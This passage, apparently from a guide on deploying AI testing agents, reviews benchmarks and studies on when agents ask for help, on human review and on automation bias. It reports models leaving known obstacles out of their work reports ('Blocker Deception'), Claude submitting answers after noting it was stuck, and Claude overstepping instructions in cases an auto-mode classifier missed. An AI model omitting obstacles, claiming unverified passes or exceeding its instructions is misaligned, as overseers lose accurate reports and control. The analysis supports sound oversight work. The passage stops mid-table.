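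Trinh and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, use the word "blocker" for a gap that prevents an agent from finishing a task correctly. They score an agent's questions with the same two rates that testers use for defects. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. Ask-F1 combines the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

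Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, a task has five blockers and the agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%, while an ordinary average would be 44%.

Ask-F1 doesn't account for the cost of questions and mistakes. An agent that asked one good question about the same task and then stopped would have a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%, more than twice the score of the agent that asked 50 questions. If each question costs the web shop $4 and each unresolved blocker leads to one $400 defect, the 50 questions cost $200 and leave one defect, for a total of $600. The single question costs $4 and leaves four defects, for a total of $1,604. The shop would be better off with the lower-scoring agent, at least until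 the reviewer tired of the questions. Ask-F1 is useful for comparing models, but a team that knows its costs should look at precision and recall separately.

### HiL-Bench: gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench, which Trinh and colleagues released in April 2026, has 300 tasks with three to five blockers each, 1,131 in total. Half the tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent changes the code of a real program. The other half come from BIRD, where it writes a database query to answer a question in plain English. Trained annotators removed or obscured information in each task to create blockers of three kinds:

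- Missing information (42%). A question asks for the number of "quick pit stops", but nothing says how short a quick stop is.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A question concerns "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from user to user.
- Contradictory information (22%). A request for statistics on northern California schools names schools in southern California.

Every blocker had to have one exact answer that the agent couldn't find or guess. The annotators rejected gaps that an experienced developer would fill with a standard value, such as three retries after a failed connection. Automated checks then kept a task only if the reference models succeeded no more than 5% of the time without any way to ask, and at least one model succeeded nearly 90% of the time with all the answers supplied. The second condition helps screen out broken tasks, which models are less likely to solve consistently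 and which made up about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro according to OpenAI's audit.

Agents discover most of the gaps only while doing the work. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database questions and a way to ask for help, but no access to the databases or the business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Questions written from the ticket alone would therefore miss most gaps of this kind. An agent might still be able to look through all the material first and then ask everything at once, but the experiment didn't test this.

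The agents put their questions to a simulated human, an older open model (Llama-3.3-70B) that compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question is about one of them, the model gives the agent the exact answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". Compared with labels from human annotators, its decisions had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it wrongly turned away about one valid question in eleven.

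The table shows the results for four models, all now superseded. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when deciding whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
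| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| **Programming** | | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

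All four models could do most of the tasks when they had the information but did far worse when they had to ask for it. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as a model that could not ask.

An agent has to resolve every blocker to solve a task, so the drop in solved tasks makes the problem look worse than it would be on work with fewer gaps. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in the database tasks, which have four each on average. If it found each one independently, it would find all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it would do so at least once 36% of the time, which is close to its actual result of 39.3%. On a ticket with a single gap, the same agent would ask about it roughly three times in five. For a team whose tickets usually lack one fact, recall (the share of blockers found) is therefore a better guide than the share of tasks solved.

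On programming tasks, no model's recall reached 40%. Gemini and Claude found a much smaller share of the blockers than in the database tasks, while the two GPT models found a somewhat larger share. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so many common programming patterns that they fill a gap with a plausible one. A term from a company's business rules is easier to recognise as undefined. Checking a web shop involves both kinds of gap, since "large order" is a business term and the right spacing between two buttons is something a model will assume it knows.

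### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, to sort more than 3,600 failed attempts by cause, and checked samples of its work by hand. Each family of models failed in a characteristic way.

The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 had to find badges for mentorship but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another, according to its business notes, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but it built its query on that column anyway. Giving these models a way to ask changed little because they seldom detected a need to use it.

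Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing gaps but often failed to act on them. It used two to five times as many tokens as the other models while exploring, and sometimes never ran the query it had been preparing. The study's most quoted figure, 45%, is the share of Claude's "alignment" failures in which it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. That was nine attempts out of 20, all from runs in which Claude had no way to ask for help. When it could ask, it did the same in eight out of 20. The sample is small, but this result is more troubling because help was available.

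Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions about databases, but the simulated human couldn't match nearly two thirds of them with a particular gap, many because they were too broad. At the web shop, a question such as "How should I handle the delivery rules?" would also be too broad. The reviewer can't tell which rule the agent is unsure of and may answer about the wrong one.

These patterns need different remedies. An agent that overlooks gaps needs an external check to expose them, such as a required list of the facts it used. If an agent writes "I cannot confirm this" in its notes and then reports a pass, an ordinary program could search the notes for such phrases and hold the result. If an agent asks vague questions, the shop can require it to name the exact value it needs and state what it will assume if nobody replies.

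### Training a model to ask

Models can learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some actions and penalises it for others. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also gained points equal to the share of blockers it had found, so finding three out of four added 0.75.

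Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained separate versions of the model on 120 database tasks and 120 programming tasks, then tested each on 30 new tasks. According to *HiL-Bench*, the team's summary, Ask-F1 rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on programming tasks, and the share of tasks solved also rose. Each version also asked better questions on the kind of task it hadn't been trained on, though the gains were smaller. The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve, rather than a set of rules about databases.

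That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out simpler explanations. Every task in training and testing had at least three blockers, so a model could do better just by learning to expect some. The same simulated human also answered questions in both training and testing, so the model may have learned how to phrase questions that this simulated human would accept. Testing the model on tasks with no blockers, and with real people answering its questions, would help show whether the conclusion is right.

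The rewards also set a threshold for asking. In a task with four blockers, a question about a new one earns 0.3 points immediately and 0.25 at the end, while an irrelevant question loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward when the chance that the question is about a new blocker is above 0.1/0.65, or about 15%. At the web shop, a $4 question that might prevent a $400 defect is worth asking when that chance is above 1%. A shop that trained its own agent would want a much smaller penalty for irrelevant questions.

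### The ranking in December 2026

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. The table shows selected entries from the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* as of 5 December 2026. The scores appear to be the percentage of the 300 tasks solved.

| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7 | ±4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3 | ±4.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0 | ±4.5 |
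| GPT 6 Astra | 65.3 | ±5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0 | ±5.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.3 | ±5.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.0 | ±5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7 | ±5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 | ±5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.3 | ±5.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 9.7 | ±3.9 |

These scores are comparable with each other but not with the paper's. The text accompanying the ranking still lists Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24% of tasks solved, which is the paper's figure for both kinds of task combined. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 in the ranking, so the later runs or their scoring must differ from the paper's.

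The best score in the ranking is about twice that of Opus 4.6, and the top three models' scores are too close to tell which is best. Opus 4.8 scored no higher than the two versions before it, so a team that upgrades its agent should test again whether it asks for help.

A single score doesn't show why a model improved. The model may detect missing information more often, make better use of the answers, or be more capable in general. Two hundred of the 300 tasks are also public, so some may be in the training data. Greater capability alone probably can't explain most of the gain, because the older models already solved most of these tasks when they had the information they needed.

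Skill at asking for help also seems to be separate from skill at finding defects. Opus 5.5 found far more defects than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in GUITAR-Bench's simple harness, but the two are level on HiL-Bench. A team that chose an agent only for how well it finds defects could end up with one that guesses instead of asking when a ticket is unclear.

Even at the top score, a fifth of the tasks remain unsolved. If that score is based on the best of three attempts, like the paper's figures, the success rate on a single attempt, which is all a web shop normally gets, could be anywhere from 41% to 80%, depending on how similar the attempts at each task are.

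### What a simulated human leaves out

The human in HiL-Bench replies at once and always gives the right answer. Real colleagues don't always do so, so the scores may not show how well an agent would work with a shop's staff.

Delay is the most obvious difference. When a reply takes two hours, the agent must decide whether to wait, carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer, or make an assumption that it can undo later. An agent checking 60 pages could finish the 55 that don't mention delivery while it waits to learn what counts as a large order. HiL-Bench doesn't test this planning, because its agents lose nothing by stopping to ask.

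The person asked may also not know the answer. The tester who receives the question about large orders may have to pass it to the finance team, or may reply "around a hundred, I think". A good agent would treat that reply as a guess and look for the delivery policy. In HiL-Bench, all answers are exact and final, so an agent can accept them all without checking and lose no points.

The simulated human in HiL-Bench is sometimes less helpful than a real person would be. It rejects broad questions, whereas a colleague might ask, "Do you mean the free-delivery limit?" It also matches each question to at most one blocker, even if the question covers several, but a busy reviewer might prefer one message with four questions to four interruptions. Precision on the benchmark may therefore understate how useful some agents' questions would be in an office.

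According to Scale Labs, the agents' instructions mention a knowledgeable human collaborator and tell the agents to ask when they find information they can't resolve. This makes the older models' low scores more striking. The same agents might well ask less at a company whose instructions don't include this.

### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides field data on how agents behave with real people, drawn from about 500,000 Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Another Claude model classified the sessions by features such as the complexity of the user's goal.

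Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often as goals became more complex, and more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex work, but their interruptions rose more slowly than Claude's questions. Interruptions were fairly rare at every level of experience, occurring in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) for new users and about 9% for experienced users. Experienced users interrupted more partly because they tend to let the agent run without approving each step.

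The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
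| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Several of the reasons for stopping, such as vague requests and missing passwords, would also stop an agent that tests software. None of them is that Claude might have misread something it was shown, so counting its questions gives no information about such errors.

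Anthropic takes the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the numbers.

The caution is warranted, because the number of questions an agent asks is hard to interpret without the number of gaps in its tasks. Suppose 1,000 simple tasks contain 100 gaps and 1,000 complex tasks contain 500. An agent that asks 50 useful questions about the simple tasks and 100 about the complex ones asks twice as often on the complex tasks, but its recall falls from 50% to 20%. Anthropic's data can't rule this out, because nobody knows how many gaps the sessions contained.

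In HiL-Bench, where the gaps are known, Opus 4.6 asked more questions than Gemini 3.1 Pro on programming tasks (4.7 per task against 2.7) but found slightly fewer of the blockers (34.6% against 36.2%).

Nearly a third of the interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, and some of those probably answered questions that Claude should have asked. These interruptions happened only when the user was watching and knew better, so gaps that neither the agent nor the user noticed don't appear in either column.

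A web shop can measure this by removing facts from tickets, much as it plants defects in pages. It might take 80 old tickets with known answers and remove one necessary fact from each of 40. The share of removed facts the agent asks about is its recall, and its questions on the 40 complete tickets show how often it asks unnecessarily. HiL-Bench has no complete tickets, but a shop needs them because most of its own tickets are presumably clear enough.

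### Obstacles that never reach the report

An agent can also notice an obstacle and leave it out of its report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

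OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the finding as the models being "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In these cases the model has encountered the obstacle but leaves it out of its report. This differs from most of the failures in HiL-Bench, because the GPT models in that study seldom detected that a fact was missing and so had nothing to report.

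For a shop, an omission like this can be worse than an unnecessary question. Suppose the price list fails to load one week, and six of the 40 defects are wrong prices. The agent checks that every page shows a price but has nothing to compare the prices with, and it still reports that the price check is complete. The six wrong prices go live, at a cost of $2,400. If the agent had mentioned the missing file in its report, someone could have restored it in a few minutes and rerun the check.

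A doubt score might not help either. If the agent has swapped the check it was given for an easier one, such as whether each page shows a well-formed price, it may be rightly confident about that narrower claim. The threshold program receives only the score, which doesn't show that the agent changed the check.

The effect of the added instructions is encouraging because it suggests that the models could report the obstacles but often didn't. Changing the wording is also much cheaper than retraining. But an instruction can only get an agent to report what it has noticed, and it may make the agent report too much, just as Moon's "I abstain" instruction made small models abstain far more often whatever the threshold. A shop that tells its agent to mention every obstacle should check that the reports don't fill up with trivial ones.

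### What the agent's instructions should require

An agent told to "report any problems" has to decide for itself what counts as a problem. It is better to tell the agent to list every check by name, with whether it carried out the check, the evidence, and a verdict of pass, fail or "cannot verify".

| Check | Carried out? | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total equals goods plus delivery plus tax | Yes | Saved page text: $45 + $5 + $4 = $54 | Pass |
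| Price matches the price list | No, the price list did not load | Error message from the file lookup | Cannot verify |
| Large orders ship free | No, no document defines "large" | Ticket and delivery policy, both searched | Cannot verify; question sent to the page owner |
| "Pay" button responds to a tap | Yes | Screenshots before and after the tap, identical | Fail |

The agent should take the names of the checks from the shop's own list. If it writes the list itself, it can leave out a check that went badly, and nobody will notice. With a fixed list, a simple program can compare each report against the list and send back any that are missing a line.

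The agent needs a separate column to record whether it carried out each check, because the verdict alone may not show this. "No price errors found" is true whether the agent compared every price or none. The column also gives the agent an easy place to report a missing file, which it might otherwise have to fit into a positive summary of completed work.

The evidence should be something a tool produced, such as a screenshot, a log entry or an error message, not the agent's description of it. Agents can describe things that aren't there, as GPT-5.4 did with the database column. A program can confirm that a file exists and dates from the current run, and can reject any pass without evidence attached. For the price check, the evidence would include the name and date of the price list, so an agent without a price list would have to leave the field blank or invent an entry that the program could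 test.

"Cannot verify" has to be an acceptable result. Counting it as a failure, or rerunning the task until the agent reports a pass, rewards guessing. The agent should also say what it tried and what would settle the question, so the reviewer can start from there.

Another line in the instructions can help expose gaps the agent doesn't recognise, by asking it to list every value and definition it used, with a source for each. In the example of the large orders, the agent would have had to write "large order = $100" and name the document that defines it that way, which might have prompted it to notice that there isn't one. If it writes "assumed" instead, a program can turn the line into a question for a person. The method won't catch everything, since an agent may not realise that it has assumed anything, but it adds only a few words to each task.

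The shop should test these instructions before relying on them. It can remove the price list from about 60 runs and count how often the agent reports that the list is missing. It should also leave the list in place for some other runs, to see whether the agent now writes "cannot verify" about checks it could have done.

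## Putting the question to a reviewer, and how often reviewers are right

When the web shop's agent escalates a page, a reviewer has about three minutes to understand the problem and decide. The quality of the decision depends partly on what the agent sends and partly on how often the reviewer notices a real fault. Many of the cost calculations so far have assumed that reviewers notice every fault.

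### What a review request contains

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that a coding agent sends when it reaches a decision it cannot or should not make alone. The agent pauses and sends the question, the options it has considered, the consequences of each, and the relevant clauses of the specification. The paper adapts this format from the "Consultation Request Pack" in *Agentic Software Engineering*, a 2025 research roadmap by Hassan and colleagues, and adds the link to the specification so that the reviewer can see where it has a gap.

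In one example, an agent is building a screen that lists refunds a page at a time. The specification requires pages but doesn't fix a method, and the existing code uses two. One counts how many entries to skip. The other continues from the last entry shown, so the list stays stable when new refunds arrive. The agent describes both, points out that refunds are mostly new entries, which favours the second, and asks which to use. An engineer can answer in one line because the agent has already searched the code.

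*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a different list: a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact, and a history of the agent's actions so far. Neither list includes what the agent did not check, so a reviewer asked about a button on the checkout page may assume the prices are fine.

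Both lists are advice, and neither source tests whether they help reviewers make better decisions. Díaz and colleagues call their framework a first step that still needs empirical validation.

### A request about a shifted button

Suppose a developer adds a gift-wrapping option to the checkout page, and on phones this pushes the "Pay" button down. The ticket asks for the option and doesn't mention the button. The agent could send this:

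| Part of the request | What the agent writes |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | May the "Pay" button on the phone checkout page sit partly below the visible screen, so that customers have to scroll to see all of it? |
| Evidence | The approved screenshot, the new screenshot, and a copy with the changed areas outlined. The button has moved down 64 pixels. On a screen 664 pixels high, the lower 26 of its 48 pixels are out of sight. |
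| Gap in the rules | The design guide requires a "Pay" button on this page but doesn't mention scrolling. |
| Not checked | The price of gift wrapping, because the price list did not load. Phones narrower than 390 pixels. |
| Option 1: approve | The page ships at 4 p.m. and the new screenshot becomes the baseline. If the shift is a fault, later tests will not flag it. |
| Option 2: send back | The developer moves the button up. Gift wrapping misses today's release. |
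| Option 3: pass on | The designer decides. Choose this if you don't know what the page should look like. |
| No answer by 3:30 p.m. | The old checkout page stays up, and the rest of the release ships. |

The reviewer has one decision to make about one element. If the question were "Does this page look right?", a reviewer who had looked only at the prices might quickly say yes. The third option matters because a reviewer who can only approve or reject will sometimes guess. An approval here covers only the button, so the price of gift wrapping stays at "cannot verify" until someone restores the price list.

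The agent's opinion is left out on purpose. Experiments with medical images suggest that a reviewer who is checking a page for faults should look at the page before seeing that opinion. The opinion was useful in the refund example, where the engineer was choosing between two workable designs.

### While the question waits

While the agent waits for the reviewer's decision on the button, it can check the other pages in the release and add up the checkout total. It can also draft the repair in a separate copy of the code if that takes little work. It shouldn't replace the baseline or start checks that depend on the button's final position.

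Díaz and colleagues point out that an unanswered question can hold up several agents at once. A team therefore needs to decide in advance who answers which kind of question and how quickly. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the agent falls back on a safe default.

When an action can't be undone, the safe default is to do nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a strict version of this. In auto mode, a second model decides whether the coding agent's riskier actions may go ahead. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks a person. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the run.

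Whether the agent should hold a web page or ship it depends on the shop's costs. If holding back a good page costs $40, the same as wrongly blocking it, the earlier cut-off of 9.1% applies. In the ranked week from the automation example, the 200 most doubtful screenshots have a 13% chance of a defect, so the agent should hold them. The next 400 have a 2.5% chance. Shipping one of these costs $10 on average and holding it costs $39, so the agent should ship them. A delay of a few hours probably costs less than $40, though, and at $10 per hold, holding and shipping would cost about the same for these 400.

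Whatever the default, the log should record that nobody answered. If it lists pages that shipped by default as "approved", the shop will think its reviewers have looked at more pages than they have.

### Recording the answer

Suppose the designer replies that the whole "Pay" button must be visible without scrolling. Díaz and colleagues would save that answer with the specification, where the next agent will find it. They recommend storing decisions and reasons instead of transcripts, so that an agent can find an answer in one lookup. They also recommend a format that any agent or tool can read. AWS would also log who decided, why and when.

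This answer is exact enough for a program to apply to every later version of the page. Repeated corrections can also become rules. In another example from Díaz and colleagues, a senior engineer makes the same correction to an agent's code three times, and the team then adds it to the file of rules that every agent loads.

An agent can also apply an old answer too widely. Anthropic examined cases where its classifier let through an action that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of them, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. The shop's record should therefore include the limits of each answer. For example, a rule about the "Pay" button on phones doesn't cover the basket page, and a designer's approval of one grey button doesn't extend to all the others.

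### How often people stop a dangerous command

A well-written request doesn't help if the reviewer approves it without looking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on this. Outside auto mode, Claude Code asks its user for permission before it runs a command. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run either way.

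The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers caught only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. By contrast, in the usability study by Campos and colleagues, people and chatbots noticed different problems, and a person made a valuable second checker.

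Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands late in a session, about 5% after 50 or more prompts compared with about 17% early on, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people at different points and don't track anyone's attention over time.

People who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to its earlier post, and 97% according to the August article. Those rates alone don't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. But by August, 62% of users had also silenced prompts, either by using the mode that bypasses them or by clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands.

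The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single permission requests. Part of the gap arises because a plan covers a whole piece of work and gives people more to disagree with, but it still suggests that people engage more with a substantial question than with a stream of small ones. This is another reason for the shop to send one request about a redesigned checkout instead of one for each screenshot.

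There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to other work:

- Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the result to justify a new default setting.
- The testers worked in a test environment. Developers whose own database is at risk may read more carefully.
- A prompt interrupts someone who is trying to get other work done, whereas the shop's reviewers are there to review.
- A command is a line of text, and recognising that it is dangerous takes different skills from noticing a fault in a screenshot.
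- The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier stopped in the experiment. In the earlier post, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using another model to grade the harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

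The classifier did worse on an earlier, harder test. Anthropic had collected 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped its instructions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Some cases were in the collection because employees had refused the action at the time, so people do sometimes catch Claude overstepping. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who already check every action carefully.

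In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is sound only if someone who reviews a few important changes does much better than testers clicking through dozens of prompts. That seems likely, but neither article measures it.

### Rare faults are easy to miss

Psychologists have found a similar weakness in people who search images. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports that this low-prevalence effect also occurs outside the laboratory. When researchers slipped mammograms with a known cancer into the normal workload of trained readers, the readers missed 30% of the cancers.

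Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to say nothing was there, but their ability to tell a target from a harmless object didn't reliably change. Professionals and novices didn't reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which may mean that weak results went unpublished and the true effect is smaller than the average.

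Another possible cause is boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who knows the shop may be less prone to it than these participants, who did a dull task online for £12.

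Escalation helps reviewers notice defects because it makes defects less rare among the screenshots they see. Defects appear in 2% of the shop's screenshots, but in 6% of the 600 that a reviewer sees when the agent automates 70%. If the rates from Wolfe and colleagues' experiment applied, reviewers would miss between 16% and 30% of the defects among the 600, so it is reasonable to assume that reviewers who are paying attention catch 80%. A better doubt score would also make reviewers more likely to notice each defect, because defects would make up a larger share of what they see.

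### When the agent's verdict comes first

Reviewers may also show automation bias, following the machine's verdict against the evidence in front of them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

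| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled the more experienced groups less, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those ratings wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI. The drop in accuracy could be different in everyday practice.

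This bias would hurt the shop where review matters. Suppose the agent escalates pages with the note "pass, low confidence". The note is right for the good pages, which didn't need review, but every page with a defect reaches the reviewer with a misleading verdict.

Having the reviewer answer first seems to limit the harm from wrong AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray readers, participants gave their own diagnosis and then saw the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (9.6 among students). The readers and the task were different from those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, so answering first may not explain all of the difference in results.

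Kunar tested whether red boxes marking suspected cancers help more when they appear with a mammogram or after the viewer's first answer. Twenty people with no medical training searched 1,000 mammograms under each condition, with a cancer in one image out of ten. Of the 100 cancers, 60 had a box in the right place, 20 had one in the wrong place, and 20 had none. Participants missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared with the image and 21% when they appeared later, with no increase in false alarms. But when the box was right, they missed more cancers if it appeared later (11% instead of 6%), perhaps because some people stuck to their first answer.

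The second look has to be compulsory. In a companion experiment where participants could choose whether to see the boxes, they viewed them for only 34% of the images and missed 32% of the cancers.

A plain message without boxes can also sway people. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested 152 people on four versions of the task. Participants missed more cancers when every image came with a verdict than when a message appeared only on suspicious ones. They missed the fewest when suspicious images were labelled "Cancer Present" and the rest had no message. The shop should avoid labels such as "looks fine", which can lead a reviewer to stop looking.

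Warnings are a weaker remedy. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, a mild warning that the software's boxes could be wrong made no difference. A strong warning made people rely on the boxes less, but when cancers were rare it reduced false alarms but not misses.

The outlines on a difference image are also automated marks. They are safer than the boxes in these experiments, which were guesses, because a pixel comparison outlines every change. But most tools discard small differences, which can leave a fault outside the outlines, where a reviewer is less likely to look. The shop can show the reviewer the two clean screenshots, take a first answer, and then reveal the outlines and the agent's opinion. If that raised the share of defects caught by eight percentage points, as in Kunar's experiment, each week the shop would ship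 about three fewer defects and save about $1,150, before counting the time for the second look.

### Remedies for missed faults

Many attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. It inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people after each image whether they had been right.

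Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe other measures that failed. In one experiment, an eye tracker was used to show people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at yet, but they searched no more thoroughly. Splitting each image in half didn't help either. Some studies found a benefit from using pairs of readers, and others found none.

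Motivation has some effect on how often reviewers miss things. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) told one group that they were missing about 40% of cancers, whatever their real results. The group then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms, because they had become more suspicious without getting better at recognising a cancer. Signing a pledge to do their best reduced people's misses in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Explaining the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers.

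The shop can copy the last of these at almost no cost by showing reviewers what happened when a wrong total went live. It shouldn't lie to them about their results, but it may want them to be more suspicious, since a missed defect costs ten times as much as a wrong block. Among the 600 escalated pages, 564 are good and 36 are defective. Each extra percentage point in the false alarm rate costs about $226, and each extra point in the share of defects caught saves $144. Making reviewers more suspicious therefore saves money if the share of defects caught rises by at least 1.6 points for every point added to the false alarm rate.

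Becker and colleagues had more success when they added known targets to the work. In one of their experiments, 32 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. The researchers mixed 50 displays that always contained a target with 150 ordinary ones, and the program circled the target after each of the 50. People found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays, compared with 68.0% without the added displays, and false alarms did not rise significantly. But in another experiment, all the added targets were the same letter, and people became no better at finding the other one. Similarly, if all the errors planted for reviewers are layout faults, the reviewers may become no better at noticing a wrong price.

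Reviewers should get feedback only after the seeded cases. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger low-prevalence effect in studies that gave feedback after each image, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there.

At the letter experiment's ratio, the shop would add 200 seeded pages to the 600 real ones each week, at a cost of $800. A gain of 7.6 points would catch about 2.7 more defects, worth nearly $1,100. The net benefit would be less than $300 a week, a small margin given that the estimate relies on an experiment in which people searched for letters. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* is less encouraging, since inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

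A second reviewer for all 600 pages would cost another $2,400. If each reviewer independently caught 80% of the defects, the second would find 5.8 of the 7.2 that the first had missed, saving about $2,300, so the shop would roughly break even. A second review of only the 200 most doubtful pages would cost $800 and save nearly $1,700. Two people tend to overlook the same subtle faults, so the real saving would be smaller, but it could shrink somewhat and still exceed the $800 cost.

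### What weak review costs the shop

Reviewing the 600 escalated screenshots costs $2,400 whether or not the reviewers pay attention, and the four defects the agent passes ship either way. The table shows the weekly total, assuming the reviewers never block a good page.

| Share of defects that reviewers catch | Defects shipped | Weekly cost |
|---|---|---|
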